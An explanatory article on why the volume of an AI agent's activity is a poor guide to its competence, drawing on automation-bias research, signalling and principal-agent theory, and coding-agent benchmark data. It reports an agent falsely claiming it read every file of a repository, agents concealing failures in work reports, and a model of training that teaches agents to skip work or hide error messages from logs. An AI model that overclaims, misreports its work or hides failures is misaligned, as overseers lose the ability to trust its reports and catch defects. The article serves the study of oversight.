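# Activity volume as a misleading signal of AI agents' competence

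## What activity volume is and why an overseer might read it as competence

Activity volume is how much an AI agent visibly does or produces: the words it writes, the steps it takes, the files it opens or changes, and the time and computing power it uses. Competence is how reliably the agent achieves what someone asked for. People who hand work to agents usually see a lot of activity but have little direct evidence of whether the work is good, so they may judge the work by the activity.

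Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 whether a payments service was ready to ship. They had planted four defects in the service's repository of 221 files. The agent identified three of them in its review and stated that it had read all 221 modules, some 11,500 lines, "not a sample". According to the log of the run, it never opened 46 of the files, including the one with the fourth defect, a running balance on account statements that ignores the direction of each entry. Much of the review is sound, and it looks thorough to whoever must decide whether to ship.

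In another run of the same task, Claude Fable 5 ended with almost the same statement, that it had reviewed all 221 files, about 11,500 lines. It had read every line, with the help of six subordinate agents, and it reported all four defects. A reader who has only the two statements cannot tell which review is complete. False claims of this kind are not rare, since Smyth and colleagues found some from each of the twelve models they tested.

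### Agents, overseers and the records they leave

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from 695 documented incidents, reports that most definitions of an agent describe a system that perceives and acts in an environment, completes tasks for a user and pursues a goal through many steps on its own. In practice, this means a language model and software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Each request, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email, is a tool call.

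The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for. The overseer is whoever checks the work, which is often the principal but may be another AI model or a colleague who reviews code. A language model that rates other models' outputs is called an LLM judge. Developers also train reward models on people's preferences between answers and use the reward models' scores to train other models, so a rater's habits of judgement can affect how agents behave.

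An agent's trace, sometimes called a "trajectory" or "transcript", is the record of its steps, its tool calls and their results. Its work report is its own account of what it did and found. When the trace contradicts a statement in the work report, as with the 221 files, that statement is an overclaim. Calling it an overclaim implies nothing about intent, and the work may still be correct.

Neither record shows whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the system when the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. If the agent says it has finished and the reservation does not exist, researchers call this a false success.

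### What counts as volume, and what counts as competence

Volume takes several forms, and an overseer may see only one or two of them. It can be the length of an answer or work report, the number of steps and tool calls in the trace, or the number of items delivered, such as files, findings, or pull requests (proposed code changes that a reviewer must approve before they join the main code). For an agent with a brokerage account, it can be the number of trades. It can also be the hours or tokens the agent uses. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, each about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate.

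Some people have treated token use as a measure of productivity. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described a leaderboard that a Meta employee had built to rank colleagues by the tokens they used, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the heaviest users. By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Meta and Amazon had scrapped their internal tracking because employees had set bots to useless tasks to climb the rankings. The case shows that token use can easily rise through work that nobody needs, but it is not evidence that agents inflate the count themselves, since people did so here.

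Competence has to be defined independently of activity volume, or the definition would already settle whether the two are related. For the release check, competence means finding the defects that exist and making the right decision about shipping. For a trading agent, it means the return it earns within the risk its principal allowed, regardless of how many trades it makes. In Anthropic's sample tests, passing depends on criteria such as whether the repaired login page rejects an empty password, while counts of turns, tool calls and tokens are listed separately as things to track. One sample does include a count in the grade, but only as a maximum, giving a customer-support agent at most ten turns to resolve the complaint.

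Reliability belongs in the definition because the same agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that all of them succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 0.75, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k about 42% for three attempts. For ten attempts, they are above 99.9% and about 6%. So a principal who receives ten candidate solutions almost certainly has a good one, but still has to find it. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a principal who acts on every result, and producing more candidates does not raise *p*.

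### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

The idea that people check machines badly is much older than language models and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that when a computer takes over control of a plant, the human operator must still watch it and step in when it fails, and that people are poorly suited to the watching. She cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing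 what the numbers are.

Bainbridge's more serious objection was that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Checking also adds work. In a study by Ephrath that she described, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

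Later researchers named the ways monitoring fails. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, usually after it has performed well for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This suggests that it has more to do with how a busy person divides their time than with laziness. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, based on attention.

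Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on wrong advice from the system. In the release check, the principal would make an error of omission by shipping the payments service because the review lists no problem with account statements. If the agent had reported a bug in code that was fine and the principal had ordered a rewrite, that would be an error of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error from aviation and task monitoring, and evidence that automation bias persists when people use AI, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

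Overreliance, a term more common in recent work on AI, means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Complacency and automation bias are causes of overreliance. Someone who never checks an agent that is always right has not overrelied on it, so experimenters have to plant errors to measure overreliance.

### How an agent differs from an autopilot

Researchers could learn a good deal about trust and vigilance by studying alarms and autopilots, but those systems produced little that corresponds to activity volume. An alarm either sounds or stays silent. An autopilot does not give the pilot a longer document after a difficult flight, and the pilot can look at an altimeter whose reading does not come from the autopilot.

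Overseeing an agent is nearly the reverse of watching a quiet control panel. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how the overseer's task has changed. An older predictive system gave its overseer one output to judge, such as a risk score. A chatbot produces open-ended text that may have no single correct answer. An agent adds a stream of plans, tool choices and intermediate results, and generates them faster than a person can meaningfully review. This is a position paper that argues from other people's findings, so it shows that the concern is reasonable but not how large the effect is. Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not carry over directly to agents, since it applies to a source on which little happens. She also warned of the opposite problem, that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse an operator.

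The other difference is that the agent writes the account of its own work. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents misrepresent what a tool returned or write reports that conceal failures. An overseer who relies on the work report is therefore using the agent's own account to guide the inspection of that agent. Bainbridge described a weaker form of this problem in process control, where automatic systems could compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it was beyond control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A fluent work report does not make failure obvious, because incomplete work can read the same as complete work.

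People use shortcuts when they have more to review than they can examine. Some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues collect found that users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and one found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Overseers could easily use volume in the same way, because it is visible at a glance and usually means something when it comes from a human colleague. A person who submits forty detailed pages has probably spent days on the problem, but an agent can write that much in minutes.

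### Three claims, and two routes to worse oversight

The worry about activity volume combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

- Volume is a poor guide to competence. This is a claim about agents, and the way to test it is to set records of activity against results. It could hold even if volume never fooled anyone.
- Overseers treat volume as a good guide. This is about people and LLM judges, and the test is to vary the amount of activity while keeping the quality of the work fixed. A rater who prefers the longer of two equally good answers shows verbosity bias. If volume did track competence closely, overseers who went by it would be making no great mistake.
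- Oversight gets worse as volume grows. This needs no belief about volume at all. A reviewer who distrusts long reports has only so many hours, and will miss more when three hundred pull requests arrive than when thirty do.

A high volume of activity can damage oversight in two ways. The overseer may see so much apparent diligence that they trust the agent too much and think checking is unnecessary. Or they may want to check but have too much material to get through in the time available. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard about both problems when they interviewed twelve regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, though volume was not always the cause. One person examined the system's work at first, then stopped once satisfied that it was good. Another evaluated less when in a hurry and just needing to finish.

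Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment bears mostly on trust. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for short Python tasks, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the supplied checks did not catch. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not match how often they were right. Each task involved a single function, and participants moved on when they were satisfied, so the quantity of material can hardly explain why they missed defects and still felt confident. The experiment cannot show that volume inflates trust, because the researchers did not vary volume and detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

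It also found that activity volume can be a misleading signal of how well humans oversee agents. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the mandatory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic and not aimed at any particular risk. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, which fits with stopping to read and think. Counting an overseer's clicks and queries is therefore not a sound way to tell whether oversight is taking place.

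Long tasks can exhaust an overseer's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as settled that humans cannot approve every action once chains of actions become long and complex. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how practitioners often have to choose between approving each step and letting the agent run, then reading only its final report. Approving each step leads to what Mitchell and colleagues and others call approval fatigue, in which users who have received enough requests stop paying close attention to what they are permitting.

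When a reviewer approves nearly everything an agent produces, it is hard to tell from outside whether the reviewer is convinced of the agent's competence or swamped by the volume of work. One way to find out is to give the reviewer more time. A swamped reviewer will use it to catch more errors, while a convinced one will finish early.

Inflated trust and exhausted attention need different remedies. An overseer who trusts the agent too much needs evidence that bears on its competence: outcomes, a record of past errors, and a list of what it left undone. More time would not help an overseer who sees no reason to use it. An overseer whose attention is exhausted needs less to check, or help in choosing what to check, for instance by reserving human decisions for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. Telling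 an overloaded reviewer to be more sceptical only adds to the backlog. Some remedies also replace one problem with the other. If the agent writes a summary of its work, the overseer can skip the trace but has to trust the agent's account.

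## Theory: when volume is evidence of competence and when it is not

An overseer can reasonably treat a large amount of work as evidence of competence if competent agents tend to produce more than incompetent ones. Bayes' rule then determines how much the volume should raise the overseer's confidence.

Suppose that half of all agents are competent, and that 80% of the competent agents and 20% of the incompetent ones produce a high volume of work. Out of 100 agents, 40 competent and 10 incompetent ones will produce a high volume. An overseer who sees a high volume should therefore put the probability of competence at 40 out of 50, or 80%. A low volume should lower the probability to 20%.

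If the incompetent agents also produce a high volume 80% of the time, the high-volume group contains 40 competent and 40 incompetent agents. The probability that a high-volume agent is competent is then 50%, the same as the overseer believed before looking. An overseer who keeps using the old figures still arrives at 80%, and so is 30 points too trusting of high-volume agents and 30 points too suspicious of low-volume ones.

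How strongly high volume indicates competence depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of high volume from a competent agent divided by the probability from an incompetent one. Multiplying the prior odds of competence by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratio is 4 in the original population and 1 in the changed one, but it can also fall below 1. If competent agents solve problems directly while incompetent ones try one repair after another, high volume might come from 40% of competent agents and 80% of incompetent ones. The ratio would then be 0.5, and seeing high volume should lower the overseer's confidence that an agent is competent from 50% to 33%.

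An overseer cannot correct outdated figures without learning how the work turned out. In the changed population, 80% of agents produce a high volume, up from 50%. Under the old figures, the share could be that high only if every agent were competent, so an overseer who watches only volume could conclude that all the agents have become competent.

### Signalling, and what happens when output becomes cheap

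One reason good workers produce more is that output takes them less effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the standard model of this. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them but can observe their education. In Spence's example, some share of the applicants have a productivity of 1 and the rest have 2. Education does not affect productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2.

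Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *T* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − *T* with it, and so skips education if *T* is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *T*/2 with education, which is more than 1 if *T* is below 2, and so gets the education. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's later experience with the people hired confirms the rule.

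Documentation could work the same way among human engineers. Someone who understands a system can write forty pages about it in less time than someone who doesn't, so the pages can identify the better engineer even if nobody needs them. But suppose a writing tool lets the weaker engineer produce pages at *y*/2 too. The weaker engineer now doesn't take part only if *T* is above 2, and the stronger one takes part only if *T* is below 2, so no threshold separates them. Spence called it a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as productivity rises, because otherwise everyone invests in the signal to the same extent.

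A fall in both groups' costs harms a signal less than the loss of the difference between those costs. If a unit costs the less productive group *a* and the more productive group *b*, the threshold has to lie between 1/*a* and 1/*b* to separate them. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, that range is 1 to 2, and if both costs drop to a tenth, it becomes 10 to 20. An employer can still tell the groups apart by asking for ten times as much, but if the threshold stays at 1.5, everybody passes. An overseer whose idea of a thorough report dates from before language models is in much the same position as an employer who keeps the old threshold.

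Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone signals and the employer learns nothing. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer takes education below *T* as proof of low productivity, but treats everyone above it as average and pays them 1.5. If *T* is less than 0.5, both groups will get the education, because it costs them less than the pay they would lose by falling short. Long work reports could come to work the same way. A developer might be reluctant to ship an agent that writes short ones, even if everybody knew that length no longer indicated competence.

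In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) extended the theory to people who buy AI help. Applicants can show their ability through an artifact, such as a written application, or through a signal that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. The tool saves weaker applicants more effort, so a slightly better artifact no longer shows greater ability, and a strong applicant may need a much better one. If the extra effort outweighs the benefit of being recognized, strong and weak applicants may submit the same thing. Even when ability remains fully visible, the extra work on artifacts can exceed the effort the tool saves. Strong applicants can stand out most efficiently by using the work trial first and adding to the artifact only when there is not enough trial time to deter imitators. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a supervised trial is probably a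 test of the outcome that the agent could not see in advance.

Hiring offers evidence that this kind of breakdown happens. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large platform for short-term work. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation better to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was also a good guide to ability, with an estimated correlation of 0.55. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. In a simulation of the earlier market with the signal removed, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

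Employers on Freelancer.com, however, relied less on how well cover letters were tailored after the platform gave some of its members a tool that writes them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that workers whose letters had been less tailored gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the difference that employers had used to judge them. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers with recent hiring experience, even though no employer could see which letters came from the tool. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

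This is encouraging for overseers of agents, but the signal in that case was tailoring, not length, and those employers had two advantages. They could observe how hired workers performed, and the platform supplied a reputation score that a cover letter could not alter. An overseer who never finds out which of an agent's reports were wrong has nothing to learn from. Spence noted that employers' beliefs can also go uncorrected when they keep certain applicants out of the market. Similarly, an overseer who sends back every short report will not discover that some were right.

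Spence's reasoning also depends on the sender paying for the signal, but the principal or the developer pays for an AI agent's tokens. If volume is evidence of an agent's competence, it must be because of how the agent works, for example because competent agents run more tests before they stop. The link between volume and competence may hold for some tasks and not for others, and we cannot tell which from theory alone.

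### When doing nothing looks like not working

Overseers can also cause the amount of work they are trying to interpret. *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, a 1994 working paper by Dow and Gorton that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1997, models investors who hire managers to run their portfolios. Managers look for profitable trades but sometimes find none, and then it is best not to trade. The client cannot distinguish a manager who is "actively doing nothing", having searched and found no good trade, from one who is "simply doing nothing".

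Dow and Gorton derived useless trading from this in three steps.

1. The client cannot pay for inactivity. A contract that rewarded managers for not trading would attract incompetent ones and let competent ones stop working.
2. The client cannot make managers pay for their losses, because their liability is limited.
3. A manager who has found nothing therefore gains by trading at random, since the trade might turn out well and holding still earns nothing.

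In a made-up example, a manager gets $10,000 if the portfolio beats its target and nothing otherwise. A random trade beats the target half the time but loses the client $2,000 on average. The manager expects $5,000 from trading and nothing from waiting, so the incentive to trade is strong. Everyone in the model is rational, and the contract is the best one the client can write. Clients accept some random trading because paying managers to do nothing would be worse.

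Economists call this churning, or noise trading, because the trades carry no information. Dow and Gorton found that the volume of churning can be large relative to the trading people do to hedge risks, and that churning may even leave everyone better off. Churning managers lose money to hedgers, who then hedge more, and the larger market lets informed managers earn more. That benefit depends on someone being on the other side of each trade, and there is no obvious counterparty when an agent makes a code change that nobody needs.

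The incentive does not have to come from a bonus. Dasgupta and Prat (2006), in *Financial equilibrium with career concerns*, started from the fact that most American mutual funds charged fees that did not depend on performance, so that a manager's main concern was to keep the client. A simpler version of their model, in Dasgupta and Prat (2003), in *Trading Volume with Career Concerns*, makes the calculation easy to follow. A share γ of managers are good and always know whether the asset will rise or fall. The rest know nothing and are right half the time if they guess. After a correct trade, the probability that the manager is good is

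γ / (γ + ½(1 − γ)) = 2γ / (1 + γ).

If γ, the probability that a new manager is good, is 20%, a correct trade raises the probability that the manager who made it is good to 33%. A wrong trade lowers it to zero, and so does not trading, because good managers always have a reason to trade. The client keeps only managers who look at least as good as a new one, so an uninformed manager has an even chance of keeping the job by guessing and no chance by not trading.

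In this simple version, clients assume that an inactive manager knows nothing, and experience never tests this assumption because every new manager trades. Dasgupta and Prat's 2006 paper gives it more support, finding that in any equilibrium without churning, clients would have to punish managers for earning high returns. Churning does disappear if clients can commit to keeping a manager through a long-term contract, because the manager then doesn't need to prove competence to keep the job.

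Developers' choices can affect an AI agent in the way that career concerns affect a person. If raters give low scores to answers such as "I checked the code and it needs no changes", training will favour agents that change something. Under this theory, unnecessary activity should be greatest in tasks where the right action is to leave things alone. Measuring what frequent traders actually earn is a separate matter and requires brokerage records.

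An agent's trace can show whether it opened the files and ran the tests before deciding to do nothing. An overseer who reads the trace can therefore distinguish a considered decision not to act from idleness, which Dow and Gorton's client cannot do with a fund manager. An overseer who sees only the number of pull requests cannot make that distinction either. Dow and Gorton thought that designing a portfolio management contract was largely a matter of making these two kinds of inactivity easier to tell apart.

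### Training on feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's preferences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this procedure teaches a model when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

Let *G*(*s*) be the true value of a run *s*, where *s* includes everything the agent did. The evaluator sees only part of the run, such as a log, and assigns it a value *G*_obs(*s*) based on a belief about what probably happened. For a policy π, which is a way of acting, *J*(π) is the average true value of its runs and *J*_obs(π) is the average value the evaluator assigns them. The developer wants a high *J*, but training on the evaluator's choices produces a high *J*_obs.

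The evaluator can err in two directions:

- overestimation error: *E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*_obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*))
- underestimation error: *E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*_obs(*s*))

Write *Ē*⁺(π) and *Ē*⁻(π) for the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can be worse than it should be, each relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- deceptive inflation: *Ē*⁺(π) > *Ē*⁺(π_ref) and *J*_obs(π) > *J*_obs(π_ref)
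- overjustification: *Ē*⁻(π) < *Ē*⁻(π_ref) and *J*(π) < *J*(π_ref)

A policy that shows deceptive inflation looks better to the evaluator than the reference policy does, and the evaluator overrates it more. With overjustification, the evaluator underrates the agent less than before and is in that sense better informed, but the agent gives up some real performance to achieve this. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on a detailed account of last week's work, when a fifteen-minute account would have left time to plan the next steps.

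In one of their examples, an agent has to install a software package. By default, the installer prints a message only if something goes wrong, so the log is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The following figures are invented to show the mechanism. The installation works 90% of the time, a success with an empty log is worth 10, a success with a long log is worth 9, and failing or skipping is worth 0. On seeing an empty log, a doubtful evaluator puts the chance that the package is installed at 50%, and a trusting one puts it at 95%.

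| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value to the doubtful evaluator | Apparent value to the trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 9 | 4.5 | 8.55 |
| Installs with a long log | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5 | 9.5 |

The doubtful evaluator's choices train the agent to write the long log (overjustification), while the trusting evaluator's choices train it to skip the work (deceptive inflation), since skipping never produces an error message. Neither evaluator gets the quiet installation, and no intermediate level of trust would help, because skipping always looks at least as good as a quiet attempt that might fail. An overseer who responds by becoming more suspicious may therefore just get longer logs.

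In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent can hide error messages by redirecting them away from the log. If the evaluator tends to treat a log without errors as a good sign, the agent learns to hide the errors. Deceptive inflation can thus reduce the amount of material the evaluator sees, so brevity is not a reliable sign of honesty.

They also proved that at least one of the two faults must appear whenever training goes wrong in this way. The trained policy is best by *J*_obs but not by *J*, so it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a policy that is best by *J* but not by *J*_obs. The gap between its apparent and true value, which equals *Ē*⁺ − *Ē*⁻, is therefore larger. Either *Ē*⁺ is higher, which with the higher *J*_obs is deceptive inflation, or *Ē*⁻ is lower, which with the lower *J* is overjustification.

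The theorem requires that the same run always produces the same observation, and it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. It does not estimate how often real agents pad or conceal. It would also not apply to an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, because their average judgement would be correct without any observations. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. Their model leaves out the agent's ability to tell the evaluator what happened, which matters a good deal for AI agents. The log depends only on the state of the system, and the agent never writes its own work report.

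Part of the problem is that the training algorithm treats the evaluator as someone who saw everything. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. The agent then learned the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to rule out the wrong policy. Nobody has an exact description of a real evaluator's beliefs, but Lang and colleagues also proved that small errors in the description cause only small errors in the result when the choices contain enough information.

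### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Even an evaluator who never misreads a log can cause trouble by rewarding the wrong thing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If an employer can count a production worker's output but cannot easily judge its quality, paying by the piece may increase output and lower quality. Another example is a dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would push out curiosity and creative thinking.

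The main example is a contractor renovating a house. The contractor divides attention between care that the homeowner cannot measure, such as attention to detail, and work with a measurable result, such as finishing on time. The effort required depends only on the total attention given, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Both kinds of attention are valuable, but the job is worth nothing without care.

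The best bonus for finishing on time is zero. With any positive bonus, the contractor can earn more without extra effort by shifting attention from care to speed, and so shifts all of it. With a penalty, the contractor ignores speed and does less work overall. With a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the time is divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The result would be the same even if completion dates were measured perfectly.

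That is an extreme case, because a minute of care and a minute of speed are perfect substitutes for the contractor. More generally, suppose an employer can measure volume (*V*) and cannot measure quality (*Q*) at all. As long as the worker puts some effort into both, the best reward for volume has the same sign as

*B*_V − *B*_Q × *C*_VQ / *C*_QQ.

Here *B*_V and *B*_Q are the values to the employer of a little more effort on volume and on quality. *C*_VQ is how much effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the worker, and *C*_QQ is how quickly quality gets harder as the worker puts more effort into it. If *B*_V is 1, *B*_Q is 2 and *C*_VQ/*C*_QQ is 0.6, the result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the employer should penalise volume even though it is useful. If effort on one makes effort on the other easier, *C*_VQ is negative and the employer should reward volume more than its own value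 would suggest. This might be true of a coding agent writing tests, if the tests make errors in the code easier to find.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this line of theory to the alignment of AI systems, with the agent as the party that optimises against its designer's measure. The match is imperfect because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a contractor on a fixed fee still puts in some effort, whereas a model learns nothing from a training run that gives every answer the same reward. Developers therefore cannot adopt the fixed fee literally, but they can score results and give no credit for length or number of steps.

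Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies that carry over more easily to agents. An employer can encourage one activity by restricting those that compete with it, and limiting the length of work reports would be one such restriction. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. For agents, this might mean rewarding one agent for the number of faults it correctly finds and leaving a different agent or a person to decide what to ship.

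### A fixed amount of attention

None of these models limits how much the overseer can read. To see the effect of such a limit, suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes to divide equally among a set of items, 10% of which contain a defect. The chance of catching a defect after *t* minutes on an item is 1 − e^(−*t*/15), which is about 49% after 10 minutes and 86% after 30.

| Items | Minutes per item | Chance of catching a defect | Defects present | Defects caught | Defects missed |
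|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 86% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 10 | 49% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 18% | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 6% | 30 | 1.9 | 28.1 |

Ten times as many items lead to about sixty times as many missed defects, although the agent's error rate stays the same. The number of defects caught also rises, but it can never exceed two. A manager who judges reviewers by the problems they find would therefore see a slight improvement while most defects were getting through. To keep the number missed at 0.14 with a hundred items, the reviewer would need about 65 minutes per item, or 108 hours in total.

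Dividing the time equally is the best a reviewer can do when all the items look alike. If the reviewer knew that all ten defects were in a particular twenty of the hundred items, spending 15 minutes on each of those would cut the number missed from 8.2 to 3.7. But if the agent chose which twenty to review and chose badly, the reviewer would miss every defect in the other eighty. Random audits don't depend on the agent's choice, but they leave most items unread.

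Some of the calculation's assumptions are probably too optimistic about the reviewer, who is assumed never to tire and to be able to find defects from the first minute spent on each item. If the reviewer first needed two minutes to understand each item, the number of defects missed among a hundred items would rise to 9.4, while the number missed among ten would hardly change. Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Defects from the same agent may have a common cause, so that finding one leads to the rest, and automatic tests can remove some before a person looks.

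The number of items also matters less than the amount of material that needs judgement. Suppose an agent splits each of the original ten items into ten equal pieces, and a reviewer needs a tenth of the time to search each piece. There is still one defect to find, and the reviewer still misses it about 14% of the time. A rising count of pull requests is therefore not a problem in itself if each request is proportionally smaller and a reviewer can understand it on its own.

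The effect of misplaced trust depends on how scarce the reviewer's attention already is. Suppose the volume of work impresses the reviewer, who stops after 100 of the 300 minutes. With ten items, the expected number of missed defects rises from 0.14 to 0.51, so misplaced trust accounts for most of the missed defects. With a hundred items, it rises only from 8.2 to 9.4. A reviewer who used all 300 minutes would still miss most of the defects, so persuading them to be more sceptical would recover little more than one defect in ten.

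## Records that set activity against results

In theory, busy agents could be better or worse than quiet ones. Researchers can check this directly on coding benchmarks, where tests show whether the agent solved each task and the trace records how much it did. Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, and it solves the task if its change passes the benchmark's tests.

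### Steps, tokens and success in coding agents

An agent's failed runs are usually longer than its successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs on SWE-bench were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent, which was consistent with its hypothesis that failing agents get stuck and go down wrong paths. In the 2,540 runs collected for *ReCast* (2026), failures averaged 25.9 steps and about 8,300 tokens, compared with 17.2 steps and 5,600 tokens for successes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which unsuccessful attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average.

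The difference in activity between successes and failures depends heavily on the model. *TensorBench* (2026) reports how many tool calls several agents made while working on a framework for tensor computations. Gemini 3.1 averaged 66 calls when it succeeded and 115 when it failed, and Claude 4.6 averaged 46 and 60. Claude 4.7 averaged 69 in both cases. Qwen3 made 123 calls even when it succeeded. An overseer who sees 69 calls therefore learns little without knowing which agent made them. That is more than Claude 4.6 averages when it fails, but about what Gemini 3.1 averages when it succeeds.

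Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail at them more often, so longer failures don't prove that extra steps are a bad sign. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, and solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones. Its successes average 30 steps and its failures 55, even though successes and failures within each group take the same number of steps.

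Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, had enough data to separate the two explanations. They analysed 9,374 runs from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. The result reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6, and the successful agents took more steps on 63% of them.

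This second comparison has its own confound, because the agents that solved a task were different from those that failed it. Stronger models may tend to take more steps. If so, making a weak agent run longer would not necessarily help it.

Running the same agent on the same task several times avoids both problems. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models, running each one four times on every SWE-bench Verified problem and ranking the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, although the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the more expensive runs, the agents more often reopened files they had already viewed and edited files they had already changed. A run can become expensive because it went wrong early, so these figures do not show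 what effect stopping the agent sooner would have had.

#### Where more work does go with success

Bai and colleagues found that heavier token use tended to go with higher accuracy across their eight models, but with large exceptions. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. GPT-5 was among the more accurate models and used, on average, over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Kimi-K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organisation that chose a model by how hard it seemed to work could easily end up with the least accurate one.

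The models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on problems that none of them solved. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably detect when they're unable to solve a problem.

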